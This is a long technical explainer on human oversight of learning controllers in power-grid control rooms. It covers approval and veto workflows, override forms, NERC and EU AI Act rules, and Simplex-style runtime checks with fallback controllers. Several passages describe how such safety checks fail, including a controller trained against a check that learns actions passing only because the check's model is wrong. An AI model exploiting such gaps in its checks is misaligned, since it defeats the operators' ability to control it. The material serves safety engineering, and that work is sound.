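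NERC sorts uses of AI in real-time operations into three modes: decision support, co-pilot and active control. These range from software that only informs the operator to software that operates equipment itself. In NERC's view, the operator has the final say. ERCOT likewise presents machine learning in its control room as decision support, which gives operators recommendations so they can decide faster at critical moments.

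*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) defines three levels of control for the AI4REALNET project, which covers electricity, railways and air traffic. Under "AI-assisted full human control", the software gathers and combines information and may suggest decisions, but a person carries out every action. Under "joint human-AI decision-making", the person and the software can each observe, decide and act independently. Under "full AI-based control", the software performs whole functions by itself while the operator directs them. If something fails at this level, the system must be able to switch to less automation so that a person can intervene in detail.

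| Option | If the operator does nothing | Nearest NERC mode | Nearest AI4REALNET level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Nothing changes | Decision support | AI-assisted full human control |
| Action after approval | Nothing changes | Co-pilot | Between AI-assisted and joint |
| Action unless vetoed | The controller acts | Co-pilot or active control | Joint decision-making |
| Action with later review | The controller acts | Active control | Full AI-based control |

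The match is only rough, because neither scheme covers what happens when the operator doesn't respond. The names also vary. In *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*, CORDIS, the EU's research information service, calls AI4REALNET's middle level "human–AI co-learning". That name is less useful in a control room because it doesn't specify whether the human or the AI may operate a breaker.

When the operator and the controller make decisions jointly, their actions can conflict, a risk that the other arrangements mostly avoid. An operator might take a line out for repair just as the controller splits a substation that depends on it. Each action is safe by itself, but together they could overload a third line. Leyli-abadi and colleagues ask for two-way communication so that both sides know who is doing what, when and how. A stricter solution is to let only the operator or only the controller act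 on a given substation at any one time, and to show on the operator's display which one is in control.

Current practice is cautious. TenneT's GridOptions tool, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe as one of the first AI-based decision aids in a transmission control room, offers only AI-assisted full human control. It looks up to 24 hours ahead and searches for several plans that would relieve congestion in different ways. It shows the advantages and drawbacks of each, so the operator can compare them instead of accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. The tool does not yet measure how uncertain its plans are, and operators cannot enter a plan of their own for comparison. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want it to prove reliable, robust and explainable before anyone tries a more advanced level.

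### An approval workflow, step by step

The Viennese company enliteAI has designed a workflow for action after approval. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, took an RL controller that they had trained to run a grid without people, and built a system around it in which a person makes the final decision. Their prototype uses a Grid2Op environment, and works like this:

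1. Monitoring software compares the grid with its limits and watches for unexpected events, such as the loss of a line.
2. When it finds a problem, for example a line heading for an overload, the controller searches for single actions or short sequences that would solve it. The learned policy steers the search towards promising ones.
3. A screen shows the operator a ranked list of the best candidates. Besides relief of the overload, the system considers other safety criteria, such as whether the grid would still satisfy the N-1 rule.
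4. The operator tests candidates in a power-flow simulation.
5. The operator confirms one of them, and the software applies it to the grid.
6. The resulting state returns to the monitoring software and appears on the operator's screen.

The operator can also set a preference in advance by choosing a number α between 0, where the controller uses only redispatch, and 1, where it uses only topology actions. Fuxjäger and colleagues tried several values on about 245 simulated days with congestion, on a model grid with 118 substations. With α at 0.5, the controller needed about a fifth of the redispatch it used at 0 and 57 per cent of the switching it used at 1. With α at 0.25, it hardly switched at all and used only 4 per cent less redispatch than at 0. Topology actions alone left about 5 per cent of the congestion in place, compared with under 1 per cent for every other setting. Operators who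 distrust frequent switching can therefore lower α instead of rejecting proposals one by one, though the effect is far from proportional to the change in α.

The weak point of the workflow is the operator's check in step 4. Fuxjäger and colleagues tested what happens to topology plans when the forecast behind them is wrong. They raised or lowered all wind output by 10 per cent, or raised it by 25 per cent in one half of the grid and cut it by 25 per cent in the other. More than three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing. A small share did much worse than doing nothing and led to potentially disastrous overloads. An operator who simulates one of those actions with the same forecast as the controller will see a good result and approve it. TenneT's staff had the same problem in 2019, when they compared two readings from one source. Approval adds most protection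 when the operator tests the action against other possible futures. Fuxjäger and colleagues were considering a tool for that.

The workflow's approval steps begin only when something is wrong. When the grid is safe, the original controller automatically returns substations to their normal layout and plants to their planned output, even though these are also switching and dispatch actions. A control room that adopts such a design has to decide whether the return to normal also needs a person's consent.

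### The time test

The controller in this workflow produces its suggestions in under three seconds. According to Fuxjäger and colleagues, the time available for a remedy ranges from several hours to a few minutes, so the computation takes up almost none of it. The person needs far longer, and whether a person can have a real say depends on this condition:

time before harm > time to notice + understand + study + act + take effect

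Suppose an overloaded line trips after 15 minutes and an operator needs 35 minutes to study the problem properly, which is the time allowed in research on when such controllers should call an operator. If the operator first hears of the problem when the overload begins, the line trips 20 minutes before the study ends. To deal with this, the operator can get a warning at least 20 minutes before the overload, have a plan ready, or leave the action to the controller.

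Twenty minutes is the minimum, since it allows only for the study. If the operator also needs one minute to notice the warning, four to understand it and two to carry out the switching, the total is 42 minutes and the warning has to come 27 minutes ahead. A topology action takes effect almost at once, but redispatch is slower. A plant that changes its output by 5 megawatts a minute needs 12 minutes to shift 60 megawatts, which brings the total to 54 minutes and the necessary warning to 39.

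A plan prepared in advance shortens the study. If the operator needs only five minutes to check that today's grid resembles the one in the plan, the total for a topology action falls to 12 minutes, which is short enough for a person to act after the overload has begun. The same plan with redispatch would take 24 minutes, which is too long. Prepared plans for short deadlines should therefore use switching or very fast plants.

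If neither a warning nor a plan is possible, either the controller has to act alone or the grid has to run with enough extra margin that the situation does not arise. The need for speed is a reason to take the person out of the decision, but it does not make the controller's decision any better, so more margin is the right choice when a wrong action would be very damaging.

A veto has to pass the same test. The countdown must give the operator time to notice, understand and study the action, which takes 40 minutes in this example, and it must end before the line trips. If the line will trip in 15 minutes, no countdown meets both conditions. If the warning comes 40 minutes before the overload, the trip is 55 minutes away and a 45-minute countdown would work. A two-minute countdown would in practice be action with later review, because an operator who stays silent for two minutes has probably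 not had time to form a view.

Whether an action can be left to later review depends on how quickly a mistake would cause harm, compared with how long people need to discover and undo it. Later review suits slight changes to a voltage set point, because the effect is small and an operator can reverse it. It is poorly suited to disconnecting customers, because reconnecting them doesn't make up for the hours they spent without power.

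The same person also has to review all of the controller's proposals. A controller that makes one every five minutes, as in Jiangsu, makes 144 in a 12-hour shift. If only one in twenty needs a full 35-minute study, those seven take about four hours. Requiring a person to approve every proposal can therefore pass the test for each action but fail over a whole shift, because operators end up approving proposals they have not examined.

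### What North American rules require

NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard (TOP-001-6) requires each transmission operator to keep its area reliable through its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions. Canadian provinces apply NERC's standards on their own timetables, and IESO's *Standards Roadmap Milestone July 2026* (2026) lists this version as enforceable in Ontario from April 2024.

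NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel to change or preserve the state of the grid's equipment. The definition excludes discussions of possible options. A controller's proposal is therefore not an instruction until an operator adopts it and passes it on. If the operator does this by phone, the communications standard COM-002-4 calls for the recipient to repeat the instruction and the operator to confirm the repetition. Commands that a controller sends straight to equipment have no such step. They are most naturally read as the transmission operator's own actions, just as commands from automatic generation control (AGC) are actions of the organisation that runs it, so the company would be responsible for them.

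Under TOP-001-6, power plant operators, distribution companies and balancing authorities (the organisations that match generation to load) must comply with a transmission operator's instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. Anyone who cannot comply must report it. A balancing authority can give binding instructions on the same terms. A conflict with the output of a company's own software is not an exception, so a generating company that runs its plants with a learning controller needs a way to impose an outside instruction on the controller immediately.

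Several other requirements in the standard affect handoff:

- Operators on shift must have the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of control and monitoring equipment. If a learning controller counts as such equipment, engineers need the control room's consent before they take it down for an update. In 2003, an analyst at MISO switched off the state estimator's trigger and forgot about it, which is the kind of event this rule should make less likely.
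- If control equipment fails unexpectedly for 30 minutes or more, the grid operator has to notify its reliability coordinator and the neighbours it knows to be affected.
- The grid operator has to make sure that someone or something assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. A line that trips after 15 minutes of overload could overload and trip between two assessments, so meeting this rule does not by itself pass the time test.
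- Some limits protect against instability or cascading, and each has a maximum time for which the grid may exceed it. NERC caps that time at 30 minutes. A study of 35 minutes is too long for any of them, so operators need plans that engineers have prepared beforehand.

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials*, or PER-003-2, requires grid operators to staff the real-time positions that carry these powers with certified system operators. For transmission, the certificate covers five areas: transmission operations, emergencies, system operations, protection and control, and voltage and reactive power. None specifically concerns supervising learned software, so an operator can be fully qualified under NERC's standard without any training in how a learned policy fails.

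### What European rules require

The European Union's main rulebook for running transmission grids, Commission Regulation 2017/1485 (the system operation guideline), makes each transmission operator responsible for preparing and activating remedial actions when its grid approaches or exceeds a limit. Distribution operators and large grid users affected by such an action must follow the transmission operator's instructions. If the action affects other transmission operators, the one planning it must assess the impact with them. Each transmission operator trains and certifies its own control room staff, whereas NERC certifies staff through a central programme.

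These duties predate the use of learning controllers in control rooms, and they apply however the company chooses an action. A transmission operator could let a controller select a remedial action, but the operator would still have to do the assessment with its neighbours. For quick actions, the practical solution is for the operators to agree in advance how far the controller may change cross-border flows.

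The EU's AI Act adds rules about the software. Its human oversight requirements, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, the company that develops such a system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A grid operator that trains its own controller may be both provider and deployer.

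Under Article 14, the system has to enable the people who oversee it, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state

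Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action. Its one rule of that kind, that two people must confirm a result before anyone acts on it, applies only to remote biometric identification. A controller that acts alone within an approved envelope can therefore be compatible with the article. Regulators will still have to work out what the power to override "in any particular situation" means for an action that is over before anyone sees it. A person can control such actions only beforehand, by deciding whether to switch the controller on and with what limits.

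A stop button is harder to provide for a grid controller than for most machines. A factory robot is usually safe when it stands still, but a grid keeps changing after its controller stops, and settings that suited the load at noon may be wrong by six in the evening. Stopping the controller is therefore safe only if a person or another system takes over, and the designers have to choose that person or system before they install the button.

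### Five ways to override a controller

"Override" covers several acts with quite different consequences. NERC's standards and Article 14 leave the details to grid operators. The table gives one workable arrangement for a controller that acts every five minutes.

| Form of override | Who holds it | How fast it works | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting one action | Control room operator | At once, if the action has not begun | Everything, including the controller, which may propose something else |
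| Narrowing the limits | Control room operator; only the people who approved the envelope may widen it | From the next action, so within five minutes | The controller, within a smaller range |
| Pausing | Control room operator | Within seconds for new commands | The controller's monitoring and calculations; equipment follows the last commands it received |
| Switching to fallback | Control room operator, or an automatic rule | Seconds to minutes, depending on how ready the fallback is | A simpler controller in place of the learning one |
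| Disconnecting | Control room operator; security staff in an agreed emergency | Seconds, through a switch outside the controller's software | Relays, governors, local voltage regulators and manual control |

Rejecting an action disturbs the grid least, but the controller may propose the same action again five minutes later, or another with the same effect. The software should let the operator reject an action for a set period, such as the rest of the shift, and record a reason for engineers to read later.

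The operator should be able to narrow the controller's limits without anyone's permission, for example by excluding a substation where a crew is working or reducing the number of switching actions per hour. Widening the limits beyond the approved envelope should require permission, since it lets the controller act in conditions for which nobody has approved it. Narrowing has a hidden risk, because a controller that learned to solve overloads with 20 substations may do badly with 12. The operator needs to see at once if the remaining actions can no longer keep the grid within its operating limits.

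Equipment may keep carrying out commands it received before the operator paused the controller. Suppose the controller orders a plant to raise its output by 60 megawatts, at 5 megawatts a minute, and the operator pauses the controller after three minutes. The plant has added 15 megawatts and will add the other 45 unless someone cancels the order. A pause can also interrupt a sequence of switching actions, leaving the grid in a layout that neither the controller nor the operator would have chosen. The pause command should therefore bring up a list of unfinished actions and let the operator complete or cancel each one.

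Switching to fallback removes the learned policy but keeps automatic control running. It suits an operator who no longer trusts the controller but has no time to do its work by hand. Disconnecting is for cases where the software may not respond to any other command, such as an intrusion or a fault in the controller's interface. The disconnect switch should cut the path between the controller and the equipment, and it must work even if the controller's computer has frozen. Security staff may also need the power to disconnect the controller, but if they use it without telling the control room, they repeat the failure of 2003, when IT staff knew of a fault and the operators did not.

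Article 14 also mentions reversing an output, which on a grid is a new action with its own risks. Suppose a controller splits a substation at nine in the morning and the operator wants to undo it at eleven. The flows have changed by then, and a line now at 90 per cent of its capacity might go to 115 per cent if the operator rejoined the two halves. A reversal therefore needs the same power-flow check as any other switching action.

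If the controller has let lines run closer to their limits, the operator may have to reduce flows before pausing it, as at Jim Bridger. The display should always show the lower limit that applies when the controller is paused.

### When neighbouring grids disagree

An operator can pause their own company's controller but not a neighbouring grid's. Suppose grid A's controller opens a line to relieve an overload, and this raises the load on a line in grid B from 95 to 105 per cent of its capacity. If B also has a learning controller, it may push the flow back five minutes later. The two controllers, each acting as trained, could keep doing this until a line trips or someone phones the other control room.

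North American rules handle such a conflict in stages. If what a transmission operator does could result in an emergency, NERC requires it to inform its reliability coordinator and the neighbours it knows would be affected. It must also help another transmission operator in the same coordinator's area on request, if it is able to and the other operator has already used its own comparable emergency procedures. If two companies have different limits for the same equipment, both must operate to the more restrictive one. For example, if A calculates that a shared line can carry 400 megawatts and B calculates 370, a controller on either side must use 370.

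If they still disagree, the reliability coordinator decides. Under NERC's standard IRO-001-4, transmission operators, balancing authorities, plant operators and distribution companies must follow the coordinator's Operating Instructions, again unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. The New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board's *Reliability Standards* list the rule as effective in that province from October 2017. A coordinator could use this power to have a company pause its controller, but only if it knows that the controller exists and what the controller is doing. In 2011 the coordinator for San Diego did not know about a separation scheme that cut off the whole region. TOP-001-6 now requires transmission operators to monitor the status of remedial action schemes, including those outside their own area that they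 have identified as necessary, but it has no equivalent requirement that names learning controllers.

Europe relies more on agreement. Its regional coordination centres mainly plan ahead of real time, and the transmission operators settle urgent problems among themselves. In January 2019, for example, five of them agreed how each would respond to another fall in frequency. This approach works well when the cause is slow or already familiar, but it is poorly suited to two controllers that undo each other's actions every five minutes.

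Grid operators can use the operating envelope to prevent most such conflicts. A and B can agree how much either controller may change the flow on the lines between them, and require a phone call between operators for any larger change. They can also let only one controller at a time act on a shared bottleneck. Each control room should be able to see whether its neighbour's controller is active, paused or on fallback, since the neighbour's grid will respond differently in each case.

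### Responsibility without control

A serious objection to giving the operator the final say is that the person on shift may be blamed for something they had no real chance to prevent, such as a bad decision the controller made in milliseconds or a bad proposal among 144. Their name is on the log and their certificate is at stake, and after an accident it is easy to point to the moment when they could have pressed a button.

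NERC's rule PER-003-2 shows how this could happen. It lets uncertified staff do real-time work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at that position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for how they perform it. The rule makes sense for people because a supervisor can watch a trainee, ask what they are about to do and stop them in time. A supervisor can do none of this with a learning controller that acts faster than anyone can read, yet the rule could easily be applied to one by treating it as another uncertified assistant.

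The objection is weaker against the current standards because they place most duties on organisations. TOP-001-6 binds the transmission operator as a company, and the company must produce the evidence of compliance. The company therefore answers to the regulator, but an employee may still be dismissed, sued or prosecuted, depending on employment contracts and national law.

The time test divides responsibility more fairly. Operators should answer for decisions that they had the information, authority and time to make, such as ignoring a clear warning for an hour. The company and the managers and engineers who approved the controller's envelope should answer for what the controller does within it when no person could have intervened. The company should put this division in writing before the controller goes live. It should also log what the operator's screen showed, when, and how much time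 remained, because an investigator who has studied an incident for months may overestimate what the operator could have done in a few minutes.

Operators should remain fully responsible for the overrides they can use in time, because managers who object that less blame will mean less attention are partly right. Holding operators responsible for the other overrides would not give them more time to act, and it would give them a reason to pause the controller at the first doubt or to approve whatever it proposes so that the log shows agreement.

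## Building the fallback controller and the rule that switches to it

A control room operator can safely switch off a learning controller only if something else is ready to run the equipment. Often the operator will not have time to decide whether to switch, so software has to decide. In the usual design, the learning controller proposes an action, an independent check accepts or rejects it, and a simpler fallback controller is ready to act instead.

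### The Simplex architecture

The design comes from control engineering. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers try new control software on a working plant without trusting the software. Many factories at the time kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop production. Simplex puts a trusted safety unit between the new software and the rest of the plant. In a demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless the controller keeps correcting it. The team invited the audience to put bugs into the software, and reported that the audience's changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

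*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can prove always works and a slow one that has been proven. The computer runs the fast program and checks whether the resulting list is in order, which takes little time. If the result is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead.

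Control commands are harder to check than sorting results, because nobody can tell by inspection whether a command to a power plant is "correct". Sha's solution is to check whether the simple controller could still keep the plant stable after the command. The Boeing 777 follows the same idea. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its backup used control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been flying for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions the backup can handle.

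The fallback does not have to do everything the learning controller does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which still builds on Simplex, calls this asymmetry fundamental. On a grid, a learning controller might relieve congestion with cheap topology actions, while its fallback uses expensive redispatch. The fallback is good enough if it keeps the grid within its limits until a person or the learning controller takes over.

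### Switching while the fallback can still cope

If the switch to the fallback happens only after a limit violation, the fallback may take over too late to protect the grid. Suppose it takes over when a line carries 490 megawatts against a limit of 500, and rising demand will add 40 over the next 15 minutes. The fallback can only redispatch, at 5 megawatts a minute, and each megawatt it moves takes 0.3 megawatts off the line. In 15 minutes it moves 75 megawatts and relieves the line by 22.5, which leaves the line at 507.5 even though every line was within its limit at the handoff. If the fallback had taken over five minutes earlier, it could have moved 100 megawatts and kept the line at 500.

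Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, call a state recoverable if the fallback can take over there and keep the system safe from then on. Their rule switches to the fallback if the proposed action could do either of two things:

- break a limit before the next decision
- leave the system in an unrecoverable state when the next decision is due

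They tested the rule on a simulated microgrid, a small local grid that can run on its own. An RL controller regulated the voltage of the microgrid's solar panels, and the fallback was a droop controller, a standard device that corrects output in proportion to the deviation. They derived a region in which the droop controller keeps the voltage within 3 per cent of its target, and based the switching rule on it.

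A test of whether the rule was too cautious used a controller that kept raising the voltage. The rule switched after 127.4 steps on average, and without it the voltage would have exceeded the limit after 130.2. Each step lasts 3.2 milliseconds, so the rule left a margin of about 9 milliseconds. It never triggered in 100 ordinary runs on each of three versions of the microgrid. The learned controller also reached the target voltage about a third faster than the droop controller, so the protection barely reduced performance. But the microgrid had at most three power sources, and the calculation behind the rule becomes much harder on a transmission grid, where every topology action changes the equations.

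*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that engineers can check a fallback controller during operation instead of proving it safe in advance. The fallback can therefore be something too complex to prove safe, such as an optimisation program or even another neural network. The safety of the system then depends more heavily on the check and the model it uses.

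### Three designs from 2026

Three recent designs apply this structure to electricity grids, each with a different check. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) simulates each action before it goes ahead. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) predicts line flows and frequency. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) measures how uncertain the learning controller is. All three papers tested their designs only in simulation.

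| | Malik (April) | Shamseldein (July) | Zhang (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's task | Prevent overloads by disconnecting lines | Adjust 48 power plants to hold frequency and exchanges | Run generators, batteries, capacitors and transformer taps at least cost |
| Fallback | Do nothing | Conventional AGC logic | An optimisation program |
| Test grids | 14 nodes, then a larger grid without retraining | A 140-node model of north-eastern North America | A 20-kilovolt grid and a low-voltage grid with 907 nodes |
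| Baselines | RL without the filter or the hierarchy | Tuned AGC | Six other RL methods |

### Simulating each action

Malik's learned policy chooses at each step between doing nothing and disconnecting one line. A safety filter then simulates the grid one step ahead and replaces the action with doing nothing if any line would exceed 98 per cent of its limit. In the full, hierarchical design, the policy sets a goal for the grid's topology and a lower layer carries it out.

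Malik stressed the 14-node grid by forcing a line out of service, and ran 20 episodes of up to 200 steps with each version.

| Version | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Rejected actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| RL with filter | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical RL with filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The filter helped, but lines still reached 114 per cent of their limits, probably because losing the line had itself caused overloads. Rejecting further actions does not remove existing overloads, so doing nothing is a sound fallback only while the grid is already safe.

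The hierarchical version did best, but its filter intervened only once every four episodes, so most of its performance came from the policy. Malik did not report a stress test of that policy without the filter. On the larger grid, every version survived all 200 steps. The filter helped the hierarchical policy there, cutting its peak loading from 98 to 87 per cent with about 12 rejections per episode. But peak loading was 88 per cent with RL alone, which had neither hierarchy nor filter, so the full design did hardly better than the simplest one.

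The preprint is also unfinished. It still contains a note about inserting the figures, and it gives the larger grid 118 nodes but only 59 lines, although connecting 118 nodes takes at least 117 lines. Its results are more useful for showing how a filter behaves than for measuring how much it helps.

### Predicting line flows and frequency

Shamseldein's controller is a decision transformer, a neural network of the kind behind language models. It learns from recorded sequences of grid states, actions and results, and then predicts the next action. The training data were 12 simulated hours of a conventional controller with random variations added. Every tenth of a second, the system works like this:

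1. The network proposes a change in output for each plant.
2. The check predicts the new flow on every line. If any flow exceeds its limit, conventional AGC logic sets the plants' output for that step.
3. If the flows pass, a simplified model predicts the frequency over the next second. AGC logic also takes over if the frequency would fall below 59.4 hertz or change faster than 0.5 hertz a second.
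4. If both predictions are acceptable, the proposal goes to the plants.

The line check uses a simple formula:

predicted flow = measured flow + sensitivity × change in generation

Suppose a line carries 480 megawatts against a limit of 500. The controller proposes to raise one plant's output by 100 megawatts and lower output elsewhere by the same total. The sensitivity is 0.3, so 30 per cent of the shifted power will flow over this line. The predicted flow is 480 + 0.3 × 100 = 510 megawatts, so the check rejects the action. The largest shift it would accept is (500 − 480) / 0.3, or about 67 megawatts.

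The formula is an approximation. Shamseldein compared it with full power-flow calculations and recommends a safety margin of about 10 megawatts. Lowering the limit to 490 megawatts, a reduction of 2 per cent of the line's capacity, halves the largest acceptable shift to 33 megawatts.

The published check also covers only the grid in its current state. To meet the N-1 rule, it would have to repeat the calculation for each credible outage.

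Shamseldein reports that the design cut accumulated area control error by over 99 per cent compared with tuned AGC, in 22 simulated episodes of 40 seconds. But tuned AGC had accumulated only 0.26 megawatt-seconds, an average error of less than 0.01 megawatts, so there was hardly any error to remove. The simulation also forced generation and load to balance at every step, which kept the frequency nearly the same under both controllers.

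In the main test, the fallback AGC logic replaced fewer than 1 per cent of the learning controller's proposals. For both training and that test, Shamseldein had swapped 14 of the 48 generators for wind turbines, which lowered the grid's inertia. With the original generators back in place, the check rejected 99.9 per cent of the proposals, and the grid stayed within its limits because conventional AGC was running it.

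### Switching when the controller is uncertain

Zhang's design uses several neural networks, each predicting the range of total reward that could follow from an action. If their predictions differ widely, their training data probably included little about the situation. The uncertainty score is the average squared distance between the individual predictions and their average. If each network predicted a single number instead of a range, predictions of 9, 10, 10 and 11 would give a score of 0.5, and predictions of 4, 10, 10 and 16 would give 18. If the score reaches a threshold, an optimisation program chooses the action instead. It uses a simplified model of the grid to find the cheapest settings that stay within the limits for the current period.

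To set the threshold, Zhang collects calibration states in which the learning controller does so much worse than a reference policy that the fallback should take over. Suppose there are 200 of these critical states and the engineers permit a miss rate of 5 per cent. They sort the 200 scores and set the threshold at the eleventh lowest, say 0.43. The ten states below it, the permitted 5 per cent, would have stayed with the learning controller, and the other 190 would have gone to the fallback.

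The true miss rate in live operation can differ from 5 per cent even if conditions resemble those in the calibration set. With 200 independent states, chance alone makes anything from about 3 to 9 per cent plausible. States from the same simulated day resemble each other, which widens the range.

The calibration guarantees nothing for new kinds of state. Zhang's critical states came from artificial disturbances such as load surges, sudden losses of solar output and price spikes. Suppose a transformer's tap changer develops a fault, and 40 per cent of the resulting critical states score below 0.43. The switching rule would miss those states. Critical states can score low because networks trained on the same data can agree on the same wrong answer. The 5 per cent figure also doesn't measure how many harmless states go to the fallback.

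The score detected unusual conditions only slightly better than the best of the simpler tests for unfamiliar states, but it was much better than all of them at ranking how badly the controller would perform. Its rank correlation with lost reward was 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match, while the simpler tests all had slightly negative correlations. A handoff rule needs this ranking because many unfamiliar states are harmless.

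Zhang then ran the complete system on the 907-node grid. With a permitted miss rate of 10 per cent, the fallback took over in 75.8 per cent of the test episodes and removed 94.0 per cent of the excess constraint cost (a measure of broken limits) in critical states. With a permitted rate of 20 per cent, it took over in 61.5 per cent of episodes and removed 88.0 per cent of the excess. Many of the tests simulated unusual conditions, so the fallback would probably act less often on ordinary days.

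### Avoiding a jump

A handoff can disturb the grid even when both controllers work properly. Suppose the learning controller has a plant at 300 megawatts and the fallback would set it to 240. If the fallback sends its own set point at once, it orders a sudden drop of 60 megawatts. The fallback should instead start from the plant's present output, as when AGC resumes after a suspension, and move gradually to 240. At 5 megawatts a minute, this takes 12 minutes.

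Error that accumulates while another controller is running the grid can cause an even larger jump, because AGC corrects in proportion to the accumulated error. With a gain of 0.1 per second, a steady error of 20 megawatts over ten minutes produces a correction of 0.1 × 20 × 600 = 1,200 megawatts. While on standby, the fallback should follow the live measurements but keep resetting its accumulated error so that its command matches the plants' present output.

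Sha and colleagues used a staged procedure to switch control to a new software unit. The new unit receives live data and calculates outputs, which the system monitors but does not use. Once those outputs settle, the system turns the old unit off and the new one on. This procedure suits a return from the fallback to the learning controller, because there is time to wait. An emergency switch to the fallback leaves no time for these steps, so the fallback has to run in the background continuously.

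A smooth transfer can also be too slow. If a line will trip in five minutes, a 12-minute ramp would finish too late, so the fallback should move the plant as fast as the equipment safely allows. Engineers need to set one ramp rate for routine handoffs and another for emergencies.

### Preventing rapid switching

If the same threshold is used to switch to the fallback and to switch back, control can alternate repeatedly between the two controllers. Suppose the learning controller proposes an action that would load a line to 101 per cent of its limit. The fallback takes over and brings the line down to 97 per cent. The learning controller's next proposal passes the check, the load rises again, and five minutes later the fallback takes over again. This could cause up to 12 handoffs an hour and wear out breakers and tap changers.

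The traditional Simplex design avoids this because the fallback, once in charge, stays there. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, found relatively little work on handing control back. The rule that Damare and colleagues use for the return is stricter than their rule for the switch to fallback. It returns control only if

safety margin ≥ m × change in the margin per step

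so that the margin would probably last for at least m more steps. Suppose m is 10 and the margin is 8 percentage points of line loading. If it is changing by 1 point per step, the rule requires 10 points and the fallback keeps control. If the change slows to half a point, the rule requires only 5 and the learning controller can return.

Shamseldein's and Zhang's algorithms have no separate condition for switching back to the learning controller. They choose between the controllers again at every step, so a state close to the threshold could cause repeated switching. A grid operator could add a minimum time on fallback, such as 30 minutes, and a limit on automatic returns. For example, after three handoffs in an hour, only a person could return control to the learning controller.

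### Half-completed actions

Some actions take several steps. To split a substation, for example, a controller may have to move three lines to another busbar and then open the breaker that joins the two busbars. A pause or a handoff can interrupt this sequence. After a pause, the operator decides what to do with the unfinished steps, but an automatic handoff needs a rule for them set in advance.

Sha and colleagues describe a rule for replacing several software units at once. The system waits until all the new units reach a steady state, then switches them on together. If any unit fails to switch over, the system goes back to the old units. A grid can't always go back this way, because reversing a switching action can cause an overload.

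The check should therefore examine every intermediate layout before the sequence starts, and reject the plan if any of them would prevent the fallback from taking over. The fallback also needs the list of unfinished commands. Engineers should store this list outside the learning controller, because a crash of that controller's computer may be what caused the handoff.

### When the check and the fallback fail too

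A check gives little protection if it uses the same bad data as the controller. Suppose the meter on the 500-megawatt line reads 480 when the true flow is 495. The controller proposes a shift of 60 megawatts, and the check approves it because it predicts a flow of 480 + 18 = 498. The true flow rises to 513, which is over the line's limit. In January 2019 a conventional controller in Germany relied on a frozen measurement for 44 hours, and a check that used the same measurement would have approved every command.

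Sha and colleagues let each controller sample the plant's state independently, much as European grid operators now need two separate sources for each tie-line reading. Software can also compare each prediction with the reading that follows. If an action should add 18 megawatts to a line and the reading does not move, the meter may have frozen. This check won't catch a meter that always reads 15 megawatts low, because its reading will still change by the right amount.

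The check's model of the grid can also be wrong. Malik's filter used the same simulator that then determined the outcome, an advantage no real control room has. Damare and colleagues set a harder test by deriving their rule from one model and trying it in a more detailed simulator, where voltages differed from the model's by an average of 0.04 to 0.12 per cent. Shamseldein has not yet tested the effect of late or corrupted measurements. Shamseldein's frequency check also treats all generators as one machine, so it cannot detect power oscillating between regions, which happened before the 2025 Iberian blackout.

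Sha lists three conditions for the simple controller: faults in the complex software must not corrupt it, it must run in time, and it must work correctly despite the faults its designers allowed for. A fallback on the same server as the learning controller may fail the first condition. In 2003 FirstEnergy's backup server also failed after it took over the stalled alarm software from the main server.

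Zhang's fallback optimises one period at a time without accounting for later ones, so it might empty the batteries in the afternoon and leave the grid short in the evening. An optimisation program can also fail to find a solution within the limits, so the design needs a last resort, such as leaving voltage to the local regulators and calling the operator.

### When caution removes the benefit

A very strict check reduces risk by rarely letting the learning controller act, but this also limits the controller's benefit. If the controller cuts losses by 4 per cent while in charge, but is in charge only a quarter of the time, it cuts them by about 1 per cent overall. The grid operator still has to pay for the software, the training and the extra handoffs. If the combined system performs only slightly better than the fallback alone, the fallback is therefore the better choice.

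Instead of rejecting the 100-megawatt shift outright, the check could reduce it to the 67 megawatts that the line can take. This would allow part of the shift while still protecting the line. The check must then examine the whole revised action, because cutting the increase at one plant without cutting the matching decrease elsewhere would leave the grid short of power.

Damare and colleagues also penalise the learning controller in training whenever it proposes an action that triggers the switch, so it learns to propose fewer of them. But this training also rewards dangerous actions that pass only because the check's model is wrong. Engineers who train a controller against a check should therefore test the controller with a different model.

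### Data centre cooling: a real plant

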